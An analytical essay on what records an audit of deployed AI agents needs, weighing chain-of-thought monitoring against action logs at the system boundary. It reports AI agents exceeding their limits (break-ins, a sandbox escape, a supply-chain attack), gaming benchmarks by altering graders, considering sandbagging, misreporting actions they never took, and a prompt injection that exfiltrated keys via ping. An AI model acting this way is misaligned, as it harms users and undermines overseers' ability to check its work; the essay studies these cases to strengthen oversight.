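# Whether auditing deployed AI agents requires logs of their reasoning or of every token

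## What an AI agent leaves on record and what an audit asks of it

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Agents now delete files, send messages and make payments this way. When an agent does harm, someone has to audit it, which means working out what it did and whether it is safe to keep using. Many agents write out reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and disagree about whether an auditor needs it. Some think nobody can judge an agent without its reasoning, or even without a record of every token (the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). Others think a trustworthy record of what the agent did to the outside world is enough. A third group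 would use both and read the reasoning selectively.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, interviewed 25 experts in and around the field for its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Among other things, they disagreed about whether watching and controlling actions will be enough to prevent harm. An agent leaves logs, reasoning text and other intermediate outputs, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives this as a reason why AI work is easier to audit than the same work done by people.

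*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a usefully ordinary case. A company's agent looks up customer records, writes an email for an employee and sends it. A day later the recipient complains that it disclosed private information. In a fuller version, the agent had first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked. The agent then changed the text, and a person approved the second attempt.

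### One turn of the loop

How much of this anyone can reconstruct depends on who could record it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and can record both. One turn runs from a user's request to the agent's closing message and may contain hundreds of tool calls.

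The harness first assembles the input. For Codex, this includes general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory, and finally the request. The harness sends all this to the model provider's server, which arranges it into the final prompt and adds a system message that the provider controls. A company running the harness can therefore log everything it sent, but only the provider can log exactly what the model received. In the email case, the company could save the operator's instruction and any rules it had given the agent about customer data.

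The server then turns the prompt into tokens, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. In doing so it computes many internal numbers, called activations, which only the party running the model can capture. When the model reasons before acting, its chain of thought is among the new tokens. Codex's harness gets that reasoning back as a short readable summary and an encrypted block. It returns the block with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Bolin is describing one provider's design, and others differ. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared the company's own models with three outside models that give access to the full text of their reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines is its own provider and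 can record every token if it pays for the storage.

The model next writes the tool call, also as text, naming a tool and giving its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call is for a shell command that displays a file, and it carries an identifying number. When the harness runs the command, outside systems can start keeping their own records. The customer database can log the query and the rows it returned, and the mail server can log the message, the recipient and the time. A boundary record collects this traffic between the agent and the world (calls with their arguments, results, messages, approvals, file and network events) where the agent cannot alter it.

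But outside systems record only what reaches them. If the policy check sits in front of the mail server, the blocked first draft never reaches the server, and its log contains only the final email. The block, the rewriting and the approval are on record only if the harness or the checking software logged them.

Last, the harness appends the tool's result to the input, under the same number as the call, and queries the model again. The new input begins with the old one, word for word, so for a short task the final request holds most of the history. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the conversation in a long task passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is again encrypted. A company that saved only the latest input could lose the customer records that the agent read an hour earlier. It could avoid this by saving each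 request as it went out.

### Generating, logging, keeping and showing

"The agent's reasoning should be available" can mean several things, and arguments about it often shift between them. It can mean that the model generates its reasoning as text, that software logs that text, that someone keeps the log for a certain time, or that certain people may see it. A deployment can meet one of these conditions and still fail the next.

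With Codex, for example, some customers choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores the customer's decryption key but none of the data. The customer's harness may still hold the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, but the customer cannot read it, and OpenAI has nothing to decrypt until the customer sends the block back. Both could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that they have no readable copy.

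A firm can also keep records without publishing them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that current databases of AI incidents are voluntary and so usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought. It recommends separately what an incident report should include and what developers and deployers should retain for investigators who ask, so a firm could follow both sets of recommendations and publish very little.

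Raw reasoning is the unedited text that the model wrote. A summary is a separate text written for users, and an auditor who has only the summary cannot know what it omits. For example, the email agent's raw reasoning might include a line noting that an account was marked confidential, while the summary is "Preparing a reply to the customer". That summary would be accurate, but an auditor could not tell from it that the agent had noticed the marking. Some providers withhold the raw reasoning even from the customer who paid for the run.

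The other distinction is between text and activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A log of every token would contain the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, but not the activations, which companies rarely store. Someone with the exact tokens can usually recompute the activations, at least approximately, but only if they also have the model. A requirement to log every token is therefore weaker than a requirement to record everything that happened inside the model, but considerably stronger than a requirement to log only the reasoning.

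### Where an overseer can look, and when

UK AISI names four places to look for evidence about an AI system, which it calls oversight surfaces. Internal activations are the traces of the model's computation. The chain of thought is the "thinking" text the model produces while working on a task. External actions are what the system does to the world outside it, and inter-agent communication is what passes between different AI systems. The email example so far involves no inter-agent communication. If one agent had pulled the customer records and handed them to another to write the message, that communication would matter a good deal, because the private detail might have been passed along unnoticed at the handover.

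The full report behind this list, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, groups the evidence differently, into five sources: behaviour, chain of thought, internals, memory architectures, and training a model to be honest about itself. Memory matters because an agent may act on a note it saved last week, and the log of today's run will include that note only if the harness loaded it into the input. In a summary for the forum LessWrong, Taylor points out that current systems store memories and exchange messages in text, but that future ones may use formats that people find harder to read.

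When auditors look matters as much as where they look. Before release, an auditor can invent situations, run the model through them as often as the budget allows, and inspect the code around it. Nian and colleagues imagine a scan of the email agent's software that finds no proper logging where the agent sends mail and no approval step where it queries customer records. Such a scan warns the company that a later investigation will be short of evidence, but it doesn't prove anything about what the agent will do. Tests before release are also limited because leading models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

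While an agent is in use, the aim is to stop harm before it happens. A monitor is a program, now often another AI model, that reads an agent's record and flags suspicious behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Monitoring that covers the calls and outputs but not the reasoning is called action-only monitoring. A monitor has little time before an action such as sending an email takes effect, but it can still request a block or a human check.

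After an incident, investigators have more time to compare sources and interview the person who approved the email, but they cannot add a field that nobody recorded. Evidence may also be lost or scattered. Nian and colleagues mention ticketing systems that strip out technical details when someone pastes in an agent's output, and deployments in which several vendors each hold part of the trail. UK AISI uses "audit" mainly for work before release, whereas Nian and colleagues use it for reconstruction afterwards. The second sense is the natural one for an agent already in service, though a sensible investigator will also ask for the old test results and the monitor's alerts.

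### Four questions for an audit

An auditor investigating the complaint about the email might want to know what happened, whether the agent broke a stated rule, why it happened, and what the agent would do in other circumstances. A record can contain enough to answer one of these questions but not another.

**What happened** covers the records the agent read, the text it sent, the recipient, the blocked draft and the approval. It also covers much of what people mean by responsibility. Nian and colleagues treat "who or what was responsible" as a separate question, to be answered by tracing a chain from the user through the agent to the tools and services it used. The links in that chain are facts about the run, but an auditor can't determine from a log how much blame each one deserves.

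**Whether the agent broke a stated rule** depends on whether a rule exists and how it is worded. Some rules are structural policies, which a machine can check against the record. Examples are "this tool needs prior approval" and a ban on outside network calls after the agent has touched a certain class of data, unless a cleaning step came in between. An auditor applying such a rule can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record does not permit an answer. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the approval rule, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues build this into a formal account of what makes a record auditable. Other rules, such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", require judgement about meaning even when the auditor has a complete copy of the email.

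**Why it happened** has the least fixed scope of the four. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes analysing a single incident as reconstructing both what happened and why, through technical, organisational and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and link each to the information needed to test it: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools. In the email example, the company would fix each kind of cause differently. A system factor might be a harness that passed whole customer records to the model when two fields would have been enough. A contextual factor might be a prompt injection, that is, text that an attacker had planted in a record to make the agent include account details. A cognitive error might be the agent mistaking the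 recipient for the account holder.

Some causes lie outside the record of any single run. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. "Why" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a condition without which the email would not have gone out, or to what the agent was aiming at, and an investigator may establish the first while knowing nothing about the second. In practice, investigators do treat finding the cause as separate work. In October 2026 UK AISI published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's programs depend on.

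A company deciding whether to switch the agent back on needs to know **what the agent would do in other circumstances**, such as whether it would have sent the first draft if no check had stood in the way, or would do the same with medical records or with no human approver. The company can't learn this from one email. Auditors can run fresh tests, or replay the incident by running the agent again from a recorded state, either unchanged or with one condition altered. Because the model samples its tokens, two runs from the same state may differ, so auditors can repeat a replay many times to measure how often the agent misbehaves. Replay needs a good enough record to start from, and Taylor recommends that developers keep logs sufficient to investigate and reproduce worrying behaviour.

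### Necessary, sufficient, useful

A record is *necessary* for a question if no auditor could settle the question without it, whatever other evidence they had. It is *sufficient* if an auditor could settle the question with that record alone. Much evidence is neither but still useful, because it makes a wrong answer less likely or helps the investigator find the right line of the log in an hour when the search might have taken a week.

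An authentic copy of the sent email is sufficient to show whether it contained the customer's address. The copy may not be necessary, since the harness's log of the tool call would contain the same text. Showing that a person approved the email requires some trace of the approval, which the copy does not provide. Whether a record is necessary therefore depends on what other records exist, and a record can become necessary when its duplicate is deleted.

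Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what an agent is doing. Its two main definitions leave open which evidence an auditor must have. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) refers to examining a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that actions or activations may be enough for monitorability, but that OpenAI has so far also relied on the chain of thought.

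Companies decide what to log before anyone has complained, so they don't yet know which of the four questions they will face. A record may be needed in only one investigation out of a hundred. Whether to keep it anyway depends on how bad that one case could be, what the record costs to store, and whom its contents might expose.

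## The case for requiring the agent's written reasoning

The best-known argument for reading what an agent writes before it acts comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and elsewhere. They worry that behaviour alone reveals too little. In a talk on the same subject, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) says it is lucky that today's models are readable. Ten years earlier, researchers expected to build agents that reasoned in long lists of numbers. People could have supervised such agents by watching what they did, Korbak recalls, but would have had "no insight into their cognition such as goals, beliefs and plans".

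The paper also gives a reason to trust this text more than a model's other writing. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers. If they don't also grade the chain of thought, training doesn't directly reward the model for making it look acceptable. The reasoning can then contain things that the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

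Korbak and colleagues offer two reasons why a model might put something incriminating in writing, which they call the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. It matters which one an auditor is relying on, because they fail under different conditions.

### The argument from need

The argument from need starts with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for that token and earlier ones, but nothing travels back down the stack. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most about 100 steps in sequence, each building on the last, before it has to write a token. Working in parallel lets it do more at each step but doesn't lengthen the sequence. Each written token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, which lets the sequence continue. With 1,000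 written tokens, the limit rises to about 100,000 steps.

Written text therefore works as memory, where the model can store an intermediate result and use it later. According to this argument, the most serious harms probably require long planning. One example is an agent copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a company's servers unnoticed. Planning that long has to pass through written tokens. Models learn to write from human text, so by default they use words much as people do, and a reader should be able to see at least part of the plan.

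Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can by default understand that chain of thought. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability is only an observation about current models, and more training could undo it. Earlier experiments have shown that language models rewarded purely for results can drift away from legible English.

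Even where both halves hold, they guarantee only that *some* of the reasoning is in the text. A model might write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest in its activations. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. The email agent from the previous section could disclose a customer's address without any planning. As companies give agents more high-stakes work, more harms may come from a single bad step that the agent already had permission to take.

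Another limit is that, although the architecture forces long computations through tokens, those tokens need not be in the part of the transcript labelled as reasoning. They may also be in tool calls, or in notes that an agent saves to a file and reads back later. If an agent keeps its working in a file, a good boundary record will contain it. The argument from need therefore supports keeping whatever text the model writes and later reads, and the chain of thought is the most obvious place to find it.

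The argument also depends on developers continuing to use this kind of architecture. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about designs that let a model do more steps internally without writing them down. In September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was using a technique that made its model Astra reveal less of its thinking. A few days later Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers believed Astra reasoned less in visible text.

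### The argument from tendency

Models also write out reasoning they could have done without, because training has left them with a habit of reasoning in text. When they exploit a flaw in a test, manipulate data or fall for a prompt injection, their written reasoning often reveals it, even though the act may not be hard enough to require such reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". According to the summary of Korbak's talk, models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to.

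Models' habit of writing out their reasoning is useful even when a task doesn't require it. Researchers have seen models write about goals their developers would disapprove of, in runs where the models took no bad action. Reviewers have also learned from the reasoning that a model had recognised that it was being tested, or had failed because of a bug in its tools.

But training can remove a habit. A developer might penalise long reasoning to save money, or grade the reasoning for tone, or the model might learn that someone is reading. Any of these could stop it from mentioning what it is doing on an easy task, though it would still need to write something on a hard one. A new architecture could instead remove the need to write while the habit survives for a time. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success so far is due to need and how much to habit. Nobody can therefore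 say how much of that success would survive either change.

Whether a task requires written reasoning also affects what an auditor may conclude from a clean log. Suppose the email agent's reasoning doesn't mention the customer's address. The task was easy enough to do without writing the address down, so the omission shows very little. If an agent had spent three days breaking into a network, a log that didn't mention the break-in would be much more surprising, provided the text was legible and complete. The authors accept that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring that reasoning can catch some misbehaviour but is not strong evidence of safety.

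A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be able to step in before any harm is done, because the reasoning comes before the tool call. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, bases its case for government interest on this chance to intervene when a model writes down a worrying intention. Companies already monitor reasoning. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) identifies OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation, from August 2025, as the first time a leading developer had explicitly said that it did so in live use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).

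### Accountability and intent

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) extend the argument to law. They argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They can point to several recent incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped a testing environment and hacked several companies.

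O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face break-in a "conspiracy" and 2026 the summer in which AI "turned guilty". In law, both words normally depend on what someone knew or meant. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025), which they wrote earlier with others, argues that agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and that developers should design agents to obey the law. Checking whether an agent obeyed a law that depends on intent requires some evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

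Existing law makes it hard to prosecute anyone when an AI agent hacks a system. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human who intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Prosecuting the company raises a similar problem. American courts can hold a corporation responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, while English courts ask whether a senior manager was acting within their authority. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that under both systems prosecutors need a human being with a guilty mind, which an AI can't supply.

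So under current law, a line of reasoning such as "the account is confidential, but I'll include it anyway" would not prove the guilty mind the law requires. But if the company's monitor had flagged that line and an employee had dismissed the alert, the log would be evidence of what the employee knew. If legislators later attached consequences to an agent's own purposes, its reasoning would be one of the first things a court asked for.

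The legal argument shows that losing the agent's written reasoning would make some cases harder to prove, but not that it would make them impossible. Prosecutors can prove a defendant's mental state by direct or circumstantial evidence, according to an article at Just Security, and in some cases by showing that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. Circumstantial evidence about an agent would include much of what a boundary record contains, such as which files the agent opened first, whether it tried again after a block, and whether it deleted anything afterwards. A good deal of civil liability doesn't depend on intent, and losing the reasoning may make no difference to the customer whose address leaked.

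### Expert judgement on reasoning and actions

The broadest expert support comes from UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews and a literature review. Taylor and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is currently the most informative monitoring signal. It helps to reveal reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and models that behave differently when tested. They also rank it among the most persuasive kinds of evidence for getting decision-makers to act. This is plausible, because an executive who would ignore an odd sequence of file accesses may well react to a sentence in which the model plans a deception.

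They conclude that action-only monitoring provides a floor for oversight but "is not sufficient on its own". It works when the action itself is clearly incriminating, such as deleting a customer database without permission. But when an agent writes subtly flawed code, it is much harder to tell from its actions alone whether the flaw was a mistake or deliberate.

An overseer might be able to fill the gaps in a record of actions without the agent's reasoning, and Taylor and colleagues consider other ways to do so. One is to examine the model's activations. Developers have begun to use simple versions of this in some products, but the more advanced techniques are not ready for broad safety-critical use. Another is to train models to be forthcoming about their own misconduct, but this work is mostly at an early stage. For now, reasoning is the best available supplement to a record of actions.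 This judgement reflects the state of the tools in 2026, draws largely on interviews, and could change.

It may have to change fairly soon. The same report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and predicts that it will unless somebody intervenes. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) added that pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. One can take this as a reason to protect readable reasoning while it lasts or, equally, to design audits that still work without it.

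### Why a pass mark is not enough

People who test agents offer further support. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, usually report only whether the agent passed or failed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these results mislead in several ways, and that evaluators can detect this only by examining the run itself.

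Agents have inflated their scores by looking up the answers online, copying a fix from a project's later history and altering the code that graded them. Scores can also be too low. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some evaluations errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. Even a correct score may be a poor measure of usefulness. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real bugs, the software's maintainers would not have accepted half of the passing solutions. Scores also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones, so an agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

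Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated passenger. They looked at pass^5, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. This makes the measure demanding and very sensitive to faults in the test. If the simulated passenger derailed one conversation in ten at random, a flawless agent would succeed on all five attempts only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

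Analysis of the logs showed that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the scores, and that pass^5 had understated what leading agents could do by nearly 50%. It also revealed kinds of failure that the scores had hidden and that would probably be catastrophic in deployment.

This is good evidence for keeping transcripts, but a transcript contains much more than reasoning. The authors use "log analysis" to mean studying an agent's inputs, execution and outputs, and most of their examples would be visible in the tool calls and results. An auditor could see without a chain of thought that an agent refunded a customer more than double the correct amount, or that it opened the file with the answers.

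One of the authors' examples does require the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a capability assessment, then answered honestly. An agent that never considered this would have produced the same outcome, so a record of actions could not distinguish the two. The authors call the reasoning chain especially important because intent often appears there before any action reflects it.

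A bad idea that the model dropped matters a good deal to an auditor predicting what the model would do if the stakes were different, even though it matters little for establishing what happened in that run.

Kirgis and colleagues say that logs are necessary for benchmark evaluation, but they don't claim that logs are sufficient. They address some of their recommendations to companies that deploy agents, and their reasoning applies reasonably well to deployment, because a customer-service agent in real use can also reach the right result by an unacceptable route.

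### The strict reading and the mild one

None of these works makes the strict claim that an audit of an agent is invalid without a log of its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues come closest in their wording, but they call the log of the whole run necessary. O'Keefe and Winter come closest in spirit, but their claim that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability is weaker than the claim that no audit can succeed without the reasoning. The strict claim would also have odd results. Without the reasoning log, an auditor who had the sent email, the approval record and the written rule would still have to conclude that they could not tell whether the agent broke the rule.

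The mild reading is that when an agent produces readable reasoning, someone should keep it and be able to consult it. The positions of Korbak and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, fit this reading. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Forum treats reasoning as one of several layers of defence. Other things being equal, it wants developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, at least until methods for reading a model's internals give similar insight, and to avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release.

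These requests mostly concern whether models continue to generate readable reasoning. Keeping that reasoning for an auditor is a further step, which regulators have not clearly taken either. LaRoche observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep any particular evidence. The most direct support for retention is Taylor's recommendation to keep logs for investigations.

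Even defenders of written reasoning disagree about whether outsiders should see it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure, because public scrutiny would push developers to sanitise what their models write. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way. They note that users could spot and report problems, but fear that developers wanting to avoid legal and reputational risk would train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

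That fear is a problem for anyone who wants the reasoning for legal accountability. The more often a log can be used against the company that kept it, the stronger the company's motive to train models whose logs contain nothing useful. Giving auditors confidential access would help, but a company that expects its agents' reasoning to end up in court would still have much the same motive.

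## The case that records of actions at the boundary are enough

Much of the appeal of auditing agents by their actions is that a company can train its model to write cleaner reasoning, but the training won't change what the mail server logged. On this view, which comes mostly from computer security, an auditor needs a trustworthy record of actions at the boundary and can treat the model as a black box.

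### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, proposes controlling agents the way operating systems control programs. An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted. When a program requests access to a file, the operating system checks the request against rules that the program can't change. Under the paper's proposal, the model proposes actions, and software outside the model, called a reference monitor, permits or rejects each one under a policy that an authorised person has set. No request may bypass the monitor, a principle that security engineers call complete mediation.

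The place where software can block an action is also a good place to record it. An agent that only considers leaking a customer's address hasn't leaked anything. To do harm, it has to send a message, delete a file or move money, and each of these goes through software that somebody controls. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the reasoning behind defences at the network's edge, which is that most of the changes an agent can make ultimately need an outbound request. Those that don't, such as deleting a local file, still go through the operating system.

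It is hard to monitor every channel through which an agent can send data. In one real attack that the position paper analyses, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and send them to an attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran ping, a command for testing network connections, without asking. It put the keys in the domain name that ping had to look up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker. The theft would have appeared in a log of shell commands but not in a log of emails and web requests.

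If an agent's actions are monitored at the boundary, the reasons for them matter much less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager to help, it makes an honest mistake, planted instructions have hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block the action.

A record of actions also works for any model, including one that writes no reasoning and one whose provider hides the raw reasoning. A mail server, for example, logs the emails an agent sends in both cases.

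### Saying that a check ran

Suppose the email agent writes "I will now check whether I may share this", and then "The check passed". Pan (2026), writing for software practitioners in *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log*, calls such a passage "evidence of narration, not evidence of execution". Pan points out that between those two sentences the agent may have called the permission tool, skipped it and guessed, called a different tool, or called the right one and ignored the result. The text could be the same in all four cases.

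An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three models 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds and onboarding new staff, and each institute ran every task ten times per model. In one refund case, the agent found that the company had internally flagged the customer as a risk. It wrote in its reasoning that it must not share the flags, then sent the customer a message that listed them and recorded that it had informed the customer "without revealing internal risk flags". An auditor who read only the agent's account would have passed this run.

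Baek and colleagues conclude that a run should be judged by what the agent actually sent, because they found agents whose claims didn't match their actions. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and didn't look at the page that followed. It said it could see a payment confirmation, though the browser still showed the payment form. It then put two flights in a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. Another agent wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, but its call to the mail tool contained no attachment. The researchers found these mismatches by having people review a tenth of the runs and then searching for similar cases, so we can't tell from their examples how common the problem is.

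*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for assessing agents, tells evaluators to find the tool call behind any claim of verification and check that the data it returned supports the claim. Anthropic goes further with the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's riskier actions. It gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's prose, so that claims such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier" can't influence the decision.

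A log of tool calls can also mislead, depending on where the calls are recorded. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) finds that the software between the model and the tool sometimes changes a call. Claude Code's tool for shell commands altered 12% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. The log should therefore include both the call the model generated and the call the tool received.

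A record that an action was allowed also doesn't prove that it happened. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a checkpoint that saves each decision before announcing it, while deliberately crashing, freezing or cutting off the systems it relied on. In 70 runs, the log contained every decision that a client received, but it also held 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late to use. An auditor who assumed that every allowed action was carried out would have been wrong about many of them. To establish that an email was sent, for example, the auditor needs the mail server's confirmation.

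### The five parts of a verdict

*Auditable Agents*, the source of the email example, gives the most detailed account of what an action record must contain. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to deliver after an incident, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part of the verdict depends on a condition the record must meet.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | What the auditor asks | Measures |
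|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions on record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| c, its context | Lifecycle coverage | What blocks, retries, approvals and handovers surrounded it? | Share of phases on record; total size of the gaps |
| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | Did the action follow the stated rule? | Share of rules the record can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery |
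| r, the responsible chain | Responsibility attribution | Who or what brought it about? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the user; average length of chain recovered |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Could someone have altered the record unnoticed? | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures; time needed to verify |

Most conditions have two measures because a log can easily satisfy one and still be inadequate. For example, a log that records only the name of each tool the agent called covers every action, but an auditor could not reconstruct any of them from it. Similarly, two logs might each miss a tenth of the phases in a run, even though one is missing a single step and the other a thousand.

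The conditions also depend on each other. If someone could have altered the record, an auditor can put little trust in the other four parts of the verdict. An auditor can't check a rule against actions or phases that are missing. Assigning responsibility requires separate evidence, since a log might include one agent's call to a service but omit the agent that gave it the job. A run counts as auditable when its measures meet thresholds that suit the deployment, though the paper offers no guidance on where to set them.

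Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because removing any one leaves part of the verdict empty or untrustworthy. This is true, but mostly because they define a verdict as having five parts, none of which is the agent's reason for acting. They say the relevant unit is the policy-relevant action, not every internal state of the model. The framework is therefore designed to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and which components were involved. It leaves open whether anyone will also need to know why the agent acted.

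### Checking the email

The framework's most practical result concerns missing fields. If a field needed to check a structural policy is absent from every step that could bear on that policy, the policy is undecidable from the record. The proof takes one line, since deciding the policy requires every such field. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, but it has large consequences for anyone designing a log.

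Suppose the company's rule is that an agent that has read customer records may not send an email outside the company later in the same run unless an authorised person has approved that email first. A machine could check this with six fields.

| Field | Likely source | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action and its outcome | Harness and mail server | Email, delivered at 14:06 |
| Recipient inside or outside the company | Mail server | Outside |
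| Class of data read | Customer database | Customer records |
| Run identifier | Harness | Same for the read and the email |
| Order of events | Timestamps or sequence numbers | Read at 14:02, approval at 14:05, email at 14:06 |
| Approval: by whom, and of which text | Approval system | An authorised employee, second draft |

The agent read customer records and, four minutes later, sent the email to an outside recipient. An employee had approved the text a minute before it was sent, so the verdict is "comply". If the approval field had been "requested, refused", the verdict would be "violate".

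Without an approval field in the log's design, the auditor still knows that the agent read the records and sent the email, and in what order. But runs with and without an approval now leave identical records, so the verdict is "undecidable". Logging any number of additional database queries or a perfect copy of the email wouldn't change it. An empty approval field can also be ambiguous, because it might mean that nobody approved the email or that the approval system failed to write anything. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking when each phase of a run begins and ends.

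Suppose the auditor then obtains the agent's full reasoning and finds the sentence "The user approved this, so I'll send it." The agent might have written this because an employee approved the second draft, because the employee had approved only the first draft, because the agent took "please deal with this customer" as permission, because an attacker had planted the claim in a customer record, or because the agent invented the approval. The rule concerns whether a person gave approval, and the sentence shows only that the model wrote that someone had.

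The sentence may still be useful as a lead. The auditor could ask the employee, or search the company's chat system for a message at about 14:05. If a message turns up, it settles the question and the auditor no longer needs the agent's sentence. It would be more worrying if the agent wrote "nobody has approved this", but that would not be conclusive, because the agent may be unable to see an approval that the harness handled separately.

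Approvals are easy to misread even when they come from people. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but accepted a sign of consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The approval field therefore has to identify the text approved. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, add that approval should come through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge.

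Read literally, the proposition is slightly too strict. If the email had gone to a colleague, the company would have complied with or without approval, yet the missing approval field would still make the rule undecidable. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) had already set out a finer method. It marks each fact in a log as true, false or unknown, simplifies the rule as far as the known facts allow, and returns whatever remains. Nothing would remain for the internal email, but for the external one the auditor would still have to find out whether an authorised person approved the text before 14:06.

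### Whether such records are practical

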